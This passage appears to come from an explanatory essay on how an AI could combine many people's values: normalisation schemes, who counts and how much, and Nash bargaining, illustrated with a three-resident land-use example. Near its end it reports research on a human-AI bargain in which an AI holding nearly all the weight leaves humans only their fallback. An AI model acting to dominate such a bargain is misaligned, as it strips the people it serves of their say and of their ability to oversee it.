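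The mathematics applies to people without change, and equal say is arguably a better principle for people than for theories, since a theory can't be treated unfairly. But equal say is different from equal concern for welfare. If Chloe would lose her home under farmland while Ana would lose a little income under wilderness, variance normalisation removes the difference in how much they stand to lose, which seems to be what matters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish between claiming that people's utilities really compare in this way, rescaling them for fairness even if they don't, and adopting a convention because there is no fact about how they compare. For people, the last two are much easier to defend. Sophie can also give a bizarre theory a tiny probability, whereas a person with bizarre values normally gets the same weight as everyone else.

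### Which options set the scale

The best, worst and average option all depend on which options are listed. Suppose the AI could also flood the whole region for a reservoir, which Ana and Ben rate at −5 and Chloe at 0. Nobody prefers the reservoir to farmland, so no sensible rule would choose it. But adding it to the list widens Ana's and Ben's ranges from 10 to 15, which raises Chloe's weight to 0.5, and the AI now picks the mixed plan instead of farmland. Variance normalisation gives her a weight of 0.49 and leads to the same choice. Chloe therefore has a reason to add the reservoir to the list.

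Variance normalisation is also sensitive to how finely someone divides the options. If the AI lists three versions of wilderness that differ only in signpost colour, which nobody cares about, Chloe's weight drops from 0.49 to 0.38 and farmland wins again. Under range normalisation, nothing changes. Armstrong considers this sensitivity a serious defect, because the world is full of details that everyone considers irrelevant, such as the exact colour of a distant star. He finds it odd that the worst possible outcome should affect the scale in range normalisation, but reports that it had the best formal properties of the methods the group studied. No method was superior in every way.

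One response, favoured by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is to set the scale once, using every option people might ever face. If the scale is instead reset for each decision, every decision is treated as having the same stakes for everyone. When there are only two options, all these methods then give each person's favourite the same advantage, so the result is a majority vote, which can lead to Condorcet's cycle, where choices go in circles. The broad version is harder to use because someone must say which options are possible and how likely each is to come up.

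Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that no rule can rank gambles consistently, respect unanimous preferences, treat everyone alike, and depend on neither the other options on the menu nor people's preferences about options off it. If the rule may depend on the menu, slightly weaker conditions lead to adding utilities, with each person's utilities scaled by their range over the menu. If it may depend on preferences about options off the menu, the range is measured over all possible options.

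An example from the economist David Pearce shows how the result can depend on which plans the scale covers. Five children are in a kindergarten. Under plan *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two plans, *x* wins by four to one. If it also covers plans under which each of the other children would die, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and *y* wins. The example is a strong reason to include plans beyond the available options when setting the scale, at least when lives are at stake.

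Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends range normalisation to people who also disagree about the facts. His axioms lead to a single rule, which averages people's probabilities and adds their utilities after scaling each person's utilities to the same range.

### Measuring against something outside

One could also compare people's utilities by using something everyone values as a common unit, instead of simply stipulating that their scales match. Caradonna and Raines work out when this is possible. Their unit can be any change that everyone welcomes, even an abstract one such as a shift in the odds of a gamble. If the same change adds one point to each person's utility, a planner can consistently treat the utilities as having a common unit.

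Several rulers may be available, and they needn't agree. Suppose the residents face a gamble between farmland and wilderness, and the AI offers them the mixed plan instead. If the odds of farmland are anywhere between two-thirds and 80%, all three residents welcome the swap, so it can serve as a unit:

| Odds of farmland in the gamble | Gain to Ana and to Ben | Gain to Chloe | Chloe's weight if the gains count equally | Choice |
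|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | Farmland |
| 72% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Mixed plan |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wilderness |

The residents have the same preferences in every row, and nothing in them favours one swap over another. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral judgment. They show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, range normalisation and a bargaining rule that multiplies utilities can all arise from adding comparable utilities measured in different units.

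Commenters on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed setting the scale so that a dollar, or a small fraction of everything a person owns, has the same value for everyone. This bases the scale on choices people make with a limited budget, so remote utopias and catastrophes don't affect it. But someone who barely cares about money would have enormous weight, because she would value everything else at a huge number of dollars. The commenter who proposed the dollar scale also found a feedback problem. The less the AI spends on someone, the more another dollar is worth to her, so her weight falls and the AI spends even less on her.

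Whose gain counts as larger can also depend on whether gains are measured in money or in another good. Suppose Ana would pay $3 for a load of firewood and Chloe would pay 50 cents, and the AI can give either a load to Ana or $2 to Chloe. In dollars, Ana's gain is larger, by 3 to 2. In firewood, Chloe's gain is larger, by 4 to 1, because $2 is worth four loads to her. Peitler and Schlag use a similar example to show that consumer surplus, the standard economic measure of what buyers gain, depends on which good serves as money.

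Researchers could instead try to measure how strongly people feel. In *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, 30 people reported how happy a series of cash rewards made them, either from 1 to 9 or with any whole number from zero up. To compare the answers, the researchers rescaled them to run from 1 to 9. They also excluded extreme answers, because one very large number would have pushed all the others towards the bottom of the scale. The measurement therefore depended on range normalisation and on a decision about whose reported intensity to disbelieve.

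Brain scans seem to offer a more objective measure, because activity in some parts of the brain rises and falls with how much a person values an option. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence of a common currency of value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* disputes the inference, because the same correlations could appear if a person looked only at the feature on which the options vary most and never computed an overall value. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* explains why. If an offer's value depends on its size and its odds, then brain activity that tracks size alone will also correlate with value over many trials. Even if Ana's brain does use a common currency for her own options, we would still need a way to convert her values into Chloe's. Matsumori, Matsumoto and Adolphs describe a Japanese project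 on comparing utilities. People commonly believe that 10,000 yen pleases a poor person more than a rich one, but the team notes that there is no scientific method for making such comparisons. It plans to record brain activity while people explore a virtual city.

Armstrong has said that combining people's utilities is much more feasible in practice than in theory. He suggests putting them on some scale that isn't too unreasonable, adding them up and maximising the sum. He offered no test of this. His claim is plausible for decisions where nearly everyone agrees or one option is far ahead, because any reasonable scale then gives the same answer. In the region, however, defensible methods give weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 1, which lead to three different plans.

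### One man against eight billion

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) asks what would happen if a very powerful AI maximised the variance-normalised sum of everyone's utilities. He assumes that the AI knows each person's utility function perfectly, so nobody can lie. He imagines that one person, Bob, gives the highest utility to one option and the lowest to all the others. Cederborg argues that the AI would choose Bob's option even if billions of people considered it the worst possible outcome.

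The arithmetic supports Cederborg. Suppose there are *N* options, and Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest. His standard deviation is about 1/√*N*, so after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, his favourite is worth about √*N* more than any other option. For an ordinary person whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the rescaled gap between worst and best is only about 3.5. If eight billion such people all put Bob's favourite at the bottom and agree on the best alternative, their combined opposition is about 28 billion. Bob outweighs them once *N* exceeds 8 × 10²⁰. Seventy yes-or-no details about the future are enough to produce that many options. Cederborg points out that the options include every possible design for a successor AI, to which this one could hand over control.

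Ordinary people might also have extreme utilities. Suppose everyone else is indifferent between most futures but dreads one in a million, including the one Bob wants. Each of them then opposes him with a force of about 1,000 instead of 3.5. This helps only a little, because Bob can still win if his future specifies 86 details instead of 70.

The argument also works with people less strange than Bob. Suppose a million members of a sect would be satisfied by any future that meets thirty yes-or-no requirements and consider all others equally worthless. They would outweigh eight billion people with evenly spread utilities. Real fanatics probably see differences between the futures they reject, which would reduce their influence, but a population of billions could easily contain some who come close to the sect's view.

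The argument is weaker where it assumes that every option counts equally in the variance. In the broad version, options count in proportion to their prior probability. If Bob's favourite had a probability of one in a million, its advantage would be only about 1,000, and 300 ordinary opponents could outvote him. But a prior over detailed futures would normally give any one of them a far lower probability. The AI could group futures that differ only in details most people ignore. Bob would then lose most of his power, because somebody had decided that the details he cares about don't count.

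Cederborg explains why the problem doesn't arise for someone like Sophie. She is choosing among a modest number of actions that she already has in mind. It would also be surprising if she believed in a theory under which an outcome is better because it is worse under her other theories, and she could give a theory like Bob a negligible probability. Some people, however, do want to hurt others, and Cederborg makes a related objection to having delegates bargain on people's behalf.

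The other averages that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered give Bob even more influence. If the AI equalises the average distance from the median, his advantage grows with *N* instead of its square root, and 35 details are enough. Range normalisation stops him, because nobody's best option can then be worth more than 1 above their worst, so two people with the opposite preference outvote him. It would also protect the region from a resident with one obsessive wish. But it would give the most influence to residents who divide nearly all plans into perfect and worthless, as Sophie's second theory does with acts.

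## Whose values count, and how much

Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range treats Ana, Ben and Chloe evenly, but it assumes that they are the right people to ask and that each should count once. Who gets included, which Baum calls standing, is a separate question from how much weight each person gets. Leaving someone out is mathematically the same as giving them a weight of zero, but people argue about the two questions differently. In the United States, for example, children's lack of a vote is a matter of standing, while it is a matter of weight that a Wyoming voter counts for far more in the Senate than a Californian.

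Designers can decide who has standing, meaning whose values count, without noticing. Baum's example is a self-driving car that can go faster, which suits its passengers, or save energy, which suits nearly everyone else. He cites a finding that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13%. If the car learns how to drive from its passengers' preferences, the passengers have standing but people who live beside the road don't.

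Some people want to build an AI on society's values instead of the designers' own because it seems fair that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Some engineers would rather not do moral philosophy, and others expect a crowd to reach better answers than one designer. Baum replies that calling the crowd's answers better requires a standard, which the crowd itself can't supply. Engineers can't avoid moral philosophy either, because they can't leave the AI to decide who counts. The fairness argument holds only in a weaker form. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", so designers can reduce their own influence but not remove it.

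### Who is in the extrapolation base

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people, or other beings, whose values an AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky would include every human alive at the time. His defence on Arbital is largely political. He argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. It covers everyone who could help the project, block it or feel cheated by it. It also covers people who can't do any of that, such as small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. Ignoring them would be nasty, their relatives might object, and they will have to live in the future the AI creates.

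Children make up a large part of this group. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that young people differ from their elders on some moral questions. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's mind entirely on the infant's own terms, it might find no wish to become an adult human, because the idea that infants should grow up comes from their genes and their parents. This is one reason he prefers a collective procedure, in which other people's wishes for the child also count.

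Excluding the dead is harder to justify. Some of them contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky's answer on Arbital is that the living can choose to include the dead, and that the dead won't complain if they don't. He is right that the dead won't cause trouble, but that doesn't show that excluding them is fair, since an isolated tribe wouldn't complain either.

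Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, since the Earth should stay habitable for another few billion years. Baum fears that an AI serving only the present generation would let it use up resources and leave its descendants to deal with the consequences. Yudkowsky also values those descendants, but he thinks some of the key decisions rightly belong to people alive now. An AI can't ask people who don't exist yet what they value, so someone would have to speak for them. The AI's choices would also affect who comes to exist. A 2016 Pew Research Center poll found that most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing human abilities, so enhanced "posthumans" may never exist if only present humans count. Counting posthumans as well would set their wish to exist against other people's wish to stay as they are.

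Even in the region, one extra person can change the outcome. With equal weights and everyone's utilities rescaled from 0 to 1, farmland beats the mixed plan 2 to 1.93. If the AI also counts one future resident who shares Chloe's values, the mixed plan wins with 2.27. If it counts two, wilderness wins with 3.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives several replies to people who want to include animals in the base. We might be wrong to think animals matter so much, and if we are right, our extrapolated selves will protect them anyway. Extrapolated animals might also want something awful, such as to rule over other animals as gods. But he acknowledges that these arguments would equally support a base made up only of the AI's builders. The builders might be wrong to include everyone else, their own extrapolated selves could include everyone if that were right, and other people's values might include something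 awful.

He therefore makes a political argument again, which is that animals don't fund the project, tolerate it or get angry about it. He argues that a vegan who wants them protected should use some of her own influence to protect them, because the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her over someone who disagrees. For similar reasons, he rejects counting the values of all intelligent life in the universe, and he adds that many of those beings might have values as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

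Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes a "sentientist" version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that includes animals and possible digital minds, because a superintelligence could help or harm them too. Baum illustrates the possible stakes with robots that manage livestock, which some farms already use. Robots that learn their values only from people could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse by replacing farmhands who have some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the livestock might treat the animals better without producing less, though in an extreme case they might set them free. But nobody knows what it is like to be a cow, so the designers would have to guess what one wants. A person can also care about a cow's welfare without asking what the cow would want if it were far more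 intelligent.

AIs are a special case because they are easy to copy. If an AI with standing shared Chloe's taste in landscapes, running two copies of it would be enough to turn the region into wilderness. Excluding AIs just because they would win every vote is also uncomfortable. Baum compares it to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

### How much each person counts

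Suppose the designers settle on Ana, Ben and Chloe alone. Chloe owns half the land and the others own a quarter each. Chloe paid for 60% of the AI, Ana paid for 40% and Ben paid nothing. Chloe also did best on a test about the region's soil and wildlife. With the same 0-to-1 scale and weights that add up to 100%, four ways of setting the weights give these results:

| Weight by | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Farmland | Mixed | Wilderness |
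|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 33% | 33% | 33% | **0.67** | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Land owned | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | **0.57** | 0.50 |
| Contribution to the AI | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.52 | **0.60** |
| Knowledge | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.55 | **0.59** | 0.45 |

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that designers can pick an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. For example, a designer who wants wilderness could weight people's values by contribution to get that outcome, then defend the rule on its merits.

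Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they let a majority override small groups. The United States gave every state two senators in 1787 partly to protect small states. Markets weight people by what they spend. Spending partly reflects how much people want something, but a rich person may pay a lot for something she hardly cares about. Weights can also depend on who participates. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and a vocal minority persisted until it used vulgar language. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better.

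If bacteria had standing, nobody would want to give each individual one vote, so one might weight beings by how sophisticated their minds are. Humans would then count for more than frogs, and a superintelligence would count for more than humans.

Weighting values by strength of feeling is difficult when people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. One person may think nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain level, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI could find both views infinitely strong. It can cap the strength it assigns them, but as Baum notes, that distorts what these people believe.

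### Would the powerful accept equal weights?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky would take advice from anyone about what the AI should do, but would delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Dennis could then recommend only a general policy, and few general policies would give him the world. Deleting names doesn't rule out every unequal weighting, however, because "count people in proportion to their wealth" is a general policy that names nobody.

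A commenter on the Arbital page argues that equal weights would provoke the conflict Yudkowsky wants to avoid, because nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved would lose most of their influence. Someone who controls 1% of the decision today would end up with one share in eight billion, which is 80 million times less. If the aim is cooperation, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. The commenter adds that other rules have plausible advocates, such as a rich woman who might propose weights based on present influence, or a mother of many children who might want future generations to count.

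Defenders of equal weights answer that agreeing on a rule matters more than finding the best one. If investors get extra votes, vegans will want votes for cows, and people who revere their ancestors will want votes for the dead. Each exception encourages the next group to hold out for its own, and while they argue, someone may first build an AI that serves only themselves. Outsiders can also check a simple instruction more easily than a complicated one. Sceptics reply that no negotiation has ever ended with equal weight for everyone in the world. They expect a few governments and company heads to make a messy deal among themselves.

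The sceptics are probably right about what the powerful would offer without pressure. But a simple demand can help weaker people apply pressure together, and "one person, one vote" was once an unlikely demand within countries. The form of any deal would depend on what each side could do without one.

### Should better-informed people count more?

In an ordinary vote, one could argue for giving more weight to people who understand the issue, but idealisation removes most of that argument. Suppose Ben knows little about soil chemistry, and the AI works out what he would want if he knew everything it knows. His ignorance no longer affects the result, so lowering his weight would penalise him for a fault the AI has already corrected. Critch's rule gives better forecasters more weight, but it too applies to people who keep their own beliefs.

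Ignorance could still reduce a person's influence indirectly. The less Ben knows now, the further the AI has to extrapolate his values, and the less certain the result will be. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to his ending up with Ana's values or Chloe's. His expected values are then 0.5 for farmland, 0.57 for the mixed plan and 0.5 for wilderness. He keeps his full weight but hardly affects the decision, because he might end up agreeing with either of them. Yudkowsky's rules about coherence also reduce the influence of unpredictable wishes, so people whose views are hard to extrapolate could lose influence in both ways.

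Another argument for giving experts more weight is that some people may be better at moral reflection. But Baum points to the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, because being brought into existence can harm people but never benefits them. If everyone acted on this, humanity would die out. Baum uses the example to question whether idealising people's values always improves them. It is also a reason to hesitate before giving extra weight to people who have thought longest about ethics.

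### A veto for the contributors

On Arbital, Yudkowsky returns to his worry about a selfish majority, this time supposing that 90% of people would still want to own artificial people as slaves after ideal reflection. Fred is funding the AI, Grace is building it and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it, and all three are appalled. Yudkowsky suggests a check in three stages:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone alive. It then works out the CEV of the contributors alone, weighted by contribution, and uses it only to answer yes or no to the result. If the answer is yes, the AI goes ahead.
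2. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV again answers yes or no.
3. If the answer is still no, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors' CEV has to judge only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow, not whether the contributors could get something better by refusing. The AI therefore removes such strategic thoughts from their deliberation. It also removes everyone else's worries about the veto, so that those worries can't change what they want. Yudkowsky finds some poetic justice in this filter, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when the builders exclude that part of them.

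One proposal is to measure people's contributions by some mixture of what they achieved, what they could reasonably expect to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. By the last measure, a nurse who gave a month's wages could count for more than a billionaire who gave a million dollars.

The check doesn't give people an equal say when it matters most, because those who contributed nothing have no veto, even if they stand to suffer. In the region, Ben would have no say in the veto, while Chloe would have the largest. Somebody must also define which motives are bad enough for the filter to remove. Some democracies take the vote from convicted felons, but Baum notes that ideas about madness have changed dramatically over time, so today's definitions of who is unfit may be wrong.

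The contributors might also veto something good. In 2004, Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and observed that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Extrapolation should make the contributors less parochial, but if we could trust their extrapolated values completely, we would have little need to extrapolate anyone else's.

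### Changing the population

All these rules take the population as given. Baum's later paper considers people who would change the population to get the AI they want. Farmland wins under equal weights only because Ben is counted. If he died or moved away, the mixed plan would beat farmland by 1.13 to 1, so Chloe has a reason to want him to die or leave.

Baum describes a country that invests in AI research and a rival that invests in weapons. The researchers finish first and, trying to be fair, build an AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The rival then kills them all, and the AI follows the survivors' values. Baum thinks governments would rarely commit mass murder to influence an ordinary AI, but control of a superintelligence might tempt them. They could also misjudge the danger to themselves, as governments did when they planned nuclear wars for decades before anyone discovered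 nuclear winter.

Past genocides have already changed which values are common among people alive today. Indigenous peoples tend to value non-human life and future generations more than other groups do, and without genocide they would make up a much larger share of humanity. An AI that counts only living people would reward the groups that committed genocide by giving their values more weight.

Someone could also change what people believe, without changing who is in the population, through propaganda or forced "re-education". Extrapolation gives some protection because people who knew more might see through the propaganda, but it can't undo killings. If AIs have standing, a single cyberattack might change the values of a million identical copies of an AI.

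Some attempts to change people's values are good, such as teaching ethics, so designers need a way to tell good influence from bad. Baum shows that a rule about counting people correctly isn't enough. If only the living have standing, a murder doesn't lead to a miscount, because the victim no longer has standing. A democracy can condemn the murder because its citizens voted to outlaw killing. In a dictatorship, where the laws don't come from the people, the designers need a moral standard that doesn't depend on adding up everyone's values. One of Baum's suggestions is an AI that mainly maximises experienced welfare and follows society's values wherever this reduces welfare only slightly.

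Designers could also fix the list of people whose values count at a date that has already passed, so that nobody could gain by killing anyone later. The AI would then have to extrapolate the values of some people who have since died, and children born after that date would have no say.

### What people say they would accept

Before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the United States about how to choose the instructions for a very powerful AI. They described it as smarter than the smartest people, neither good nor evil, and simply very good at following instructions. It might be a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. For each role, respondents judged five ways of setting its instructions:

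- whatever the company that made it wants
- whatever a wide range of people say they prefer
- the values of the people using it
- what its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever the AI believes will have the best outcome for society.

One version of the questions asked how an AI should work and another asked how far people would trust it, which made 30 combinations. In every role, respondents disliked leaving the choice to the company, especially when asked about trust. They favored following the users' own values, but not when the AI was advising a government. Across the roles, they most favored the best outcome for society. In earlier surveys by the same team, people disagreed about particular moral issues but said they would accept procedures such as democracy for settling them.

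These survey answers are mildly encouraging for indirect normativity, since people seem willing to let a procedure decide. They are much weaker evidence about whose interests should count, or how much. A respondent who thinks cows count and one who doesn't can both support "the best outcome for society", each expecting the AI to agree with them. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to decide whether to accept a procedure after seeing it produce a result they hated. The questions were hard to understand, too. Participants in four trial runs misunderstood what kind of AI the researchers meant, and only the fifth version worked.

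### Would one bad ruler's values be acceptable?

At the other extreme from equal weights, the objective might count only one person's values. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even a brutal ruler's extrapolated values would probably lead to a good future, and certainly a better one than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He is responding to people who want the United States to win a race to build powerful AI because they fear China's leader would otherwise build it first. He thinks that if racing makes human extinction much more likely, it is a worse risk than China's leader winning.

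Habryka mainly argues that much of what rulers do wrong comes from having to stay in power. Someone with an obedient superintelligence no longer has to rig elections or get rid of disloyal generals. Putin also has friends and people he loves, and Habryka thinks that reaching the top selects more for competence than for cruelty. A vengeful ruler might torture an enemy forever, which would be horrible, but the universe could still contain vastly more happy people. Habryka is more than 90% confident that Putin wouldn't create the enormous numbers of new victims needed to outweigh them.

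Commenters replied that some people enjoy domination for its own sake and would want the suffering itself. A religious zealot might also still want sinners in hell after he stopped believing in God, because that had become his idea of justice. A selfish ruler might not populate the universe at all, and instead use its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. There would then be little happiness to weigh against the terror. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, who would eventually spread through the universe.

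Others doubted that such a ruler would reflect at all. His extrapolated values might be decent, but if the AI obeys his orders, it will act on the values he has now. This seems the most serious objection, because it applies to any ruler who dislikes changing his mind, even if he isn't unusually cruel.

Even if Putin did reflect, 90% confidence in a good future might not be enough. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 10% chance of a hellish one. If the hellish future is worth −1, the gamble is worth 0.8, much better than extinction. If it is worth −10, the gamble is worth −0.1, slightly worse than extinction. One commenter rated Putin's control of such an AI as worse than extinction.

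Habryka still wants broad representation, and he wouldn't simply hand the future to whoever races fastest, because that would reward people for endangering everyone else. He considers a commitment to destroy everything rather than let the most reckless racer win, but only against people whose racing made disaster meaningfully more likely.

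## Bargaining for a compromise

If Ana, Ben and Chloe had to agree on a plan, each would turn down any plan that was worse for them than having no agreement. An AI could look for the plan they would settle on, without first deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should agree to when both can gain from a deal but they prefer different deals. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, also works for larger groups. It is the option *x* that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible:

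(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × …

Here *d*₁ is what the first person expects to get without an agreement, and the list of such numbers, one for each person, is the *disagreement point*. The rule excludes options that leave anyone below their own number.

Suppose that failing to agree would be worth 0 to each resident:

| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Chloe's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
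| P: all farmland | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q: mixed | 8 | 8 | 10 | **640** |
| R: all wilderness | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The mixed plan wins because each of the other plans leaves somebody with no gain. Lotteries don't improve on it. A 90% chance of the mixed plan and a 10% chance of wilderness gives Ana and Ben 7.2 each and Chloe 12, for a product of 622. With farmland in place of wilderness, the product is 605.

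The rule does not require a common scale. If Ana multiplies her numbers by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the mixed plan still wins. Under the plain sum, the same change switched the winner from wilderness to farmland. Adding a constant to her numbers also makes no difference, because her fallback changes by the same amount.

Close to the winning option, the product behaves like a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their gain. For the mixed plan, the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/10, or 1, 1 and 0.8 when multiplied by 8. With these weights, the plan scores 8 for each resident and 24 in total, and nothing scores higher. So it both maximises the weighted sum and equalises the weighted gains. Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* traces this connection to Lloyd Shapley in 1969. But wilderness also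 scores 24, so an AI using the sum could choose either. Designers also couldn't set these weights in advance, because the weights depend on which plan wins.

Unlike a weighted sum, the product can also be larger for a lottery than for any of its possible results. For the two agents who would otherwise fight over paperclips and staples, a fair coin toss raises each one's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, and no other odds give a larger product.

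Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, doubt that favouring lotteries in this way is a virtue. They treat the moral theories that an undecided person finds plausible as parties to a bargain. A donor torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity may want to split her money. If every dollar to a theory's preferred charity counts equally under that theory, the product rule ranks an even split and a coin toss for the whole sum as equally good. Most donors who want to split their money would probably be less happy with the coin toss.

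### Nash's conditions and a rival rule

Nash assumed that the two people are equally skilled at bargaining, know each other's preferences and can agree to lotteries. He wanted a solution that meets four conditions:

- It depends on people's preferences, not on the units of their utility functions.
- No available agreement is better for both people.
- If their positions are perfectly symmetrical, they gain equally.
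- If some options drop out but the agreed one remains, they still agree on it.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions. The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains, and uses units in which each person gains 1 from it. No other agreement can have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing in a small chance of it would then push the product above 1. In a larger, symmetrical set of agreements whose gains add up to at most 2, the two people must gain 1 each. The real set is smaller but still contains the agreement with the largest product, so by the last condition they choose it there too.

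In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so letting Bill keep it would raise the total gain from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

The last condition is the most disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and derived a rule that gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Under Nash's rule, Ana and Ben each get 80% of their best outcome and Chloe gets a third of hers. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives all three about 55%, through a lottery with a 68% chance of the mixed plan and a 32% chance of wilderness.

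If wilderness became impossible, Nash's rule would still choose the mixed plan, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give farmland some chance, because Chloe could no longer hope for 30. People who find this reasonable think a bargainer's best possible outcome affects what she can fairly expect. But under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, as under range normalisation, an option nobody ends up with can change the agreement.

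### Unequal weights

Nash's rule treats the parties alike, but designers can give them unequal weights by raising each person's gain to a power:

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × …

Kalai (1977) showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that dropping the symmetry condition leaves this family of rules. Two people with identical preferences count as one person with their combined weight, so Ana and Ben count as a single farmer with a weight of 2.

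The mixed plan stays the best choice if Chloe's weight is between 0.5 and 1. If her weight is 2, the agreement becomes a lottery with a 25% chance of wilderness. The lottery is worth 6 each to Ana and Ben and 15 to Chloe. If she has nearly all the weight, wilderness is nearly certain.

Even then, nobody does worse than their fallback. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the rule to a bargain between humans and an AI. As the AI's share of the weight approaches 100%, the result approaches the AI's favourite among the agreements that humans would accept. Humans then get only their fallback, unless the AI has to give them more to make the partnership worthwhile for itself. They are protected mostly by what they could do without the AI, which may not be much.

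### Better fallbacks and threats

The zeros in the region were an assumption. Suppose Chloe buys enough land to keep much of the region wild on her own, so that failing to agree would be worth 15 to her and still 0 to the others. Or suppose she gains nothing from failure but threatens to salt Ana's and Ben's fields, which would leave each of them at −12:

| Disagreement point (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Agreement | Ana and Ben get | Chloe gets |
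|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Mixed plan | 8 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 15 | 50% mixed, 50% wilderness | 4 | 20 |
| −12, −12, 0 | 50% mixed, 50% wilderness | 4 | 20 |
| −12, −12, −3 | 60% mixed, 40% wilderness | 4.8 | 18 |

Chloe gains exactly as much from the threat as from the land. The last row shows that the threat still benefits her if she would lose 3 points by salting the fields. An AI that used the actual disagreement point would therefore reward people for becoming more dangerous to their neighbours.

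Nash had excluded this in 1950 by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats by having each side first choose what it will do if talks fail. These choices set the disagreement point. This may describe well how ruthless people bargain, but it is a poor reason to give Chloe more wilderness.

One reply is to fix the disagreement point so that threats can't move it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including doing nothing, letting a randomly chosen party decide, and giving each party its own worst outcome. In the original table, each party's worst outcome scores zero. But using the worst outcomes brings back the problem with the unwanted reservoir. Adding the reservoir to the list of options lowers the farmers' fallback to −5 and creates a 21% chance of wilderness,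 even though nobody has threatened to build it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst outcomes only on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the reservoir.

The philosopher David Gauthier prefers a hypothetical starting point that excludes whatever the bargainers could gain by preying on each other and the harm they could threaten. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) makes a related complaint that bargaining theories lack a concept of boundaries. A baseline that respected boundaries would let Chloe refuse to sell her land but give her nothing for threatening to salt someone else's.

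Someone still has to decide where the boundaries are, and the farmers may think Chloe had no right to buy up the valley. Powerful people may also reject the result. If a government expects to get more by racing to build its own AI than by signing a deal with a fair disagreement point, it has no selfish reason to sign. The powerful are more likely to accept a deal with a realistic disagreement point, because it gives them more.

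### Which rule do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. They asked adults in the United States to advise an imaginary health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. In one scenario, the groups would save these amounts per visit:

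| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
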